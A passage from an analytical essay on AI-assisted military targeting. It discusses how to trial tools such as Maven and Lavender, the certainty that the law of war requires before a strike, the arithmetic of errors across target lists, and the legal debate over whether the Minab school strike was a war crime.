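Critics doubt that armed forces want these tools enough. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that engineers have optimised targeting systems for pattern recognition and nomination rather than for limiting civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski largely agree. Faster approvals could also cancel out the gains. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who favours the tools, complains that planners fighting the Islamic State in Syria sometimes waited more than 45 days for a target's approval. If better checks shorten that wait, commanders may strike more often. If a tool halved civilian deaths per strike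 but the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would still rise by half.

CNA's 2,000 cases cannot settle the question, because all of them are strikes that harmed civilians. A program that raised an alarm every time would look perfect on them. A proper test would compare strikes planned with the tool to strikes planned without it, under the same rules and in the same place and period. A force could do this by issuing the tool to randomly chosen units a few months before the rest. Investigators who did not know which units had the tool would then examine every strike, including those nobody complained about. They would record the total number of strikes, the share that harmed civilians, and whether each strike's target was the right one.

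If one strike in seven harms civilians, as in Somalia before Maven, such a trial would need about 300 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a tool halves that rate. At the Yemen campaign's rate of about 3%, it would need about 1,500 in each group. Somalia never had enough strikes, but the air campaign against Iran, with about 13,000 targets, had several times as many as it would need.

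The test should also compare a new tool with other ways of reducing civilian harm, not just with doing nothing. After 2009, international forces in Afghanistan cut civilian harm by 20% within a year by tracking incidents, studying their causes and rewriting commanders' orders. JCOA found no apparent harm to the mission or to the forces' own safety. A new tool ought to reduce civilian harm by more than these measures did, or reduce it further when used with them.

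At present the US military could not separate its past strikes that used AI from those that did not. In February 2024 it hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said Maven had helped to find them. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, and the military later accepted responsibility. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had meant. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that its researchers have read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

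## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

An army that records unidentified dead men as enemies reverses the rule that the law of war sets for the moment before an attack, when anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. That rule comes from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), a treaty that lawyers call Additional Protocol I. Three of its articles deal with uncertainty:

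- Article 50: in case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian".
- Article 52: in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy's military.
- Article 57: those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is.

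Articles 50 and 52 cover what a commander must do if he is still unsure, while Article 57 covers how hard he must try to become sure. None of them gives a percentage. In *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis for Just Security, retired US Army lawyer Orenstein (2026) explains that what is "feasible" depends on the time, resources and conditions of the operation. Soldiers under fire may manage only a 20-second check, but an analyst with a week can do much more.

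More than 170 states have ratified the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they must still follow customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Orenstein treats Article 52's definition of a military objective and Article 57's precautions as custom. Just Security takes a similar view of Israel's obligations and notes that the core rules are much the same whether the enemy is a state or an armed group. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. Israel's Supreme Court came close to it in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which puts a heavy burden of proof on the attacking army.

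### The American position

The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute. Under the 2023 revision, commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" a military objective. This presumption is the starting point for a good-faith judgement.

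Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Another Lieber Institute commentary suggests that the word "presumption" may only restate the older guidance to act in good faith on available information. Lawfare, a legal site, reports that the Army's legal handbook rejects the presumption for objects and applies one good-faith test to all targets. When the Department of Defense announced the revision, it also pointed to a new section on verifying targets and said the law did not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

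How much the presumption of civilian status protects people depends on what it takes for information to "indicate" a target. In the worked example of a million adults, an officer could honestly say that a flag from the tool indicates a fighter, even though only 8% of the flagged people are fighters. If a single flag is enough to remove the presumption, it protects no one the software flags.

### Near certainty and reasonable certainty

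U.S. presidents have sometimes set policies stricter than the law. Barack Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside war zones, which once applied in Somalia, required "near certainty" about the target and the safety of civilians. Donald Trump replaced these rules in 2017. The New York Times reported in 2021 that his version still required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but in some countries required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. Joe Biden tightened the rules in 2022, and according to press reports in early 2025, Trump loosened them again. Officers have to obey such policies, but a president can change them without changing the law.

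American rules of engagement have also defined positive identification as reasonable certainty. The card US soldiers carried in Iraq in 2003 required reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target.

The American intelligence agencies' 2015 standard for written analysis uses "nearly certain" for probabilities of 95% to 99%. The strike policies did not adopt that scale, but if near certainty meant the same thing there, it would allow one to five wrong targets in every 100, or 130 to 650 across the roughly 13,000 targets struck in Iran. Reasonable certainty has no published numerical equivalent. The nearest comparison is "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal law, which American federal judges put at about 90% on average when C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed them for a 1982 article.

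### Why most lawyers refuse to give a number

Read literally, "in case of doubt" means that 99% certainty is not enough. No army fights by that standard, because it would rule out nearly every attack on someone out of uniform. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule for persons applied only to substantial doubt that remained after commanders had assessed the information reasonably available. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol is stricter about checking and requires planners to ask for more information if they have even slight doubt.

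The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a middle position in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with his information, could reasonably have believed the person attacked was a combatant. It did not say how probable it had to be that the person was one.

Few writers on targeting propose a numerical threshold for certainty. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued against a fixed threshold in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2019, because the certainty a reasonable attacker demands depends on the circumstances. A fixed threshold would also have practical problems. Analysts who do not know how many fighters live in a district cannot reliably calculate the probability that one man there is a fighter. Commanders might treat a threshold such as 90% as a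 goal and stop checking once they reached it.

A classifier already has a threshold that somebody chose. If an army refuses to say how much certainty the law requires, it leaves that decision to whoever sets the threshold, and testers have no standard for judging the tool's precision. An army could set a minimum precision for tools without using the same number to judge individual attacks. For example, it could reject any tool whose lists fall below 95% precision in the place where it will be used, and still require an officer to examine each name.

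### One target at 90%, and a list that is 10% wrong

An officer who is 90% sure of each of 1,000 targets should expect about 100 to be wrong, and so should an officer who approves a list of 1,000 names with a known 10% error rate. The expected number of civilian deaths is the same in both cases. But the duty to verify applies to each attack, and the second officer may have approved the list without assessing any target individually.

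The average can also hide large differences between names. Suppose 800 names on a list of 1,000 each have a 99% chance of being right and the other 200 each have a 54% chance. The list is 90% right overall, but about 92 of its 100 errors are among the 200 weak names. Spending half an hour checking each of those would take 100 hours. An officer who knows only the average has no reason to check them first, and will approve 200 strikes that are each only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

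Courts have long been wary of convicting or blaming someone because of a group he belongs to. In a 1977 example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. The organisers could sue any spectator and show that he probably sneaked in, but most people think the spectator should win, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A high score from Lavender is better evidence, since it depends on the person's own phone and contacts. But an officer who does not open the record knows little about the man except that he is on the list.

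The scale of an operation also changes what a commander knows. At 90% certainty, one strike will probably hit the right person, but after 44 independent strikes the chance that all were right is below 1%. A commander who approves 37,000 names at that rate should expect about 3,700 of them to be wrong, although he cannot tell which. The usual defence of honest mistake therefore applies much better to his belief about each man than to his belief about the whole list.

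### Weighing a wrong strike against a missed target

Some people would set the certainty needed by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the chance that the target is real, B the number of deaths that a correct strike prevents, and C the number of innocent deaths in a wrong one. A strike then prevents p × B deaths on average and causes (1 − p) × C. It saves more lives than it costs only if:

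p > C ÷ (B + C)

All the figures below are invented, and they assume that a correct strike harms no bystanders.

| Possible target | Deaths prevented if right | Innocent deaths if wrong | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior fighter asleep at home | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| An organiser of attacks | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A man about to fire a rocket at a crowded market | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| A barracks that may now be a school | 2 | 150 | 99% |

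On these figures, the 90% reported for Lavender just fails the test for a junior fighter. If five relatives would die with him whether or not he is a fighter, no degree of certainty would be enough. The same calculation can help decide when to keep checking. Suppose that one in 1,000 old records conceals a school with 150 people inside. Striking every site on a list of 1,000 such records without further checks would kill an average of 150 people in schools, a far greater loss than the few weeks of analysts' time needed to check the list.

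The third row is a problem because it permits an attack on a man who is 90% likely to be a civilian. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque objects to this kind of balancing because it would let soldiers kill people who are probably civilians whenever enough is at stake. The rule of proportionality does allow an attacker to cause foreseeable civilian deaths that are not excessive relative to the military advantage, but only as a side effect of attacking a real military objective. It does not allow him to aim at a probable civilian because the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. The attacker would also be the one estimating B, and he has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

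The objection shows that the stakes alone can't determine how certain an attacker must be, but they can still raise the requirement. A commander could first require a reasonable belief that the target is real, whatever the stakes, and then demand more certainty as the harm of a mistake grows. The market attacker would fail the first test at 10% certainty, and the attacker of the possible school would fail the second at 95%.

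### Was Minab a war crime?

American forces struck the school in Minab relying on a record that still described it as part of a naval base. In September 2026 a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of certainty is enough to justify a criminal investigation but far short of what a conviction requires. The mission noted that it had neither an American response to its requests nor the Pentagon's unpublished findings.

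The mission found that the attackers were reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk and went ahead, but it did not claim that anyone set out to kill children. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, says the investigators considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than simple negligence. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says they concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully" in the sense of recklessness. President Trump's statement in June that nobody had intentionally attacked a girls' school does not rebut the finding of recklessness.

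According to Reuters, the mission reported that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Anonymous officials instead described an old database record. If the mission is right, the claims about both the building and the commander's presence needed checking.

Lawyers distinguish a breach of the law of war, for which a state is responsible, from a war crime, for which a person can go to prison. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) starts from the point that not every violation is a war crime. A breach is easier to establish. Orenstein sees the strike on a civilian building as a violation on its face, though the American good-faith test could excuse a reasonable belief. He considers the failure to verify a separate violation, because the site was fixed, the imagery was public and the planners could have looked. Human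 Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the outdated intelligence. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), another Just Security analysis, published in November, examined whether the strike was a violation and left American accountability to a second article.

The dispute about a war crime is about the attackers' state of mind. The tribunal in the Galić case held that recklessness was enough for a wilful attack on civilians. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that such rulings established a general rule of customary law. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and Orenstein thinks an error caused by old database entries falls well short of that standard. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so a trial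 there is unlikely in any case.

Several lawyers who do not defend the strike think the mission's reasoning was thin. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes that reasoning while expressing no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, wrote that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Marta Bo, interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), said that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness or intent.

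The officers' knowledge about the list may matter more than their knowledge about the school. CNN's sources said the software had warned that records were old, apparently across the whole Iranian database. Suppose officers believed that one record in 1,000 was wrong. The risk for any given building would be 0.1%, which few people would call substantial, but the chance of at least one wrong target among 1,000 would be 63%. It is hard to prove recklessness about the school from such a general warning. Recklessness about the list is much easier to prove, but the law has no settled rule for when that counts as recklessness about a particular target on it.

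The defence of honest and reasonable mistake depends on whether other commanders might have made the same error in the same circumstances, according to a discussion of an Israeli strike in The Cipher Brief's *This Is What Happens When the Basic Rules of War Are Ignored*. One precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor recommended against pursuing the aircrew or the senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. The United States still paid China compensation.

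Central Command's officers could make the same argument, since the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the record. The argument is strongest for whoever entered the coordinates and weakest for whoever decided to skip a recheck, because weeks of planning had left time for one. Orenstein considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic than a war crimes charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. They would still have to identify a particular person who had the duty and neglected it. He wrote in March, before CNN reported the software's warnings.

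Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after such an attack. The obstacle at Minab is that reasonableness depends on what the officers saw and what they could have checked, and the Pentagon holds those records.

### Verifying with decision-support software

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses Lavender to show that verification has several stages. The army has to decide who may legally be attacked, classify a particular person as a member of that group, and then identify and locate him. An error rate for one stage doesn't show how often the others go wrong. Counting police officers as fighters, for example, is a mistake at the legal stage. *Civilian person*, a glossary entry from the International Committee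 of the Red Cross, defines civilians in a war with an armed group as people who belong to neither a state's armed forces nor an organised armed group. The label on the training data can therefore decide whether a man is treated as protected.

The good-faith test has a related weakness, because the "information available" to a commander has already passed through analysts. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) examines how analysts' cognitive biases affect the judgement that something is a military objective. The Kabul analysts sincerely believed that Zemari Ahmadi was a bomber, so they would pass the good-faith test, and the fault can be found only by examining how they reached that belief. Orenstein raises the same worry about software, which may lend an old misclassification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

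The Red Cross accepts that decision-support systems can help armed forces gather and analyse information faster, including information that protects civilians. It says these systems should support human judgement and never replace it, and that the people who plan and decide on attacks must make the legal assessments themselves. This position would rule out approving Lavender's names without looking at the evidence, but it would not by itself determine how many wrong names are acceptable.

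American policy in 2026 has emphasised speed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), on decision support and the duty to verify, opens with Defense Secretary Hegseth's promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and build an "AI-first" force. No state appears to have adopted a rule in 2026 that caps the error rate of nomination software or requires armies to measure it. Article 57 may already partly require measurement, since testing a tool on recorded cases before using it is a feasible precaution for an army able to do so, and the army would need a reason for not taking it.
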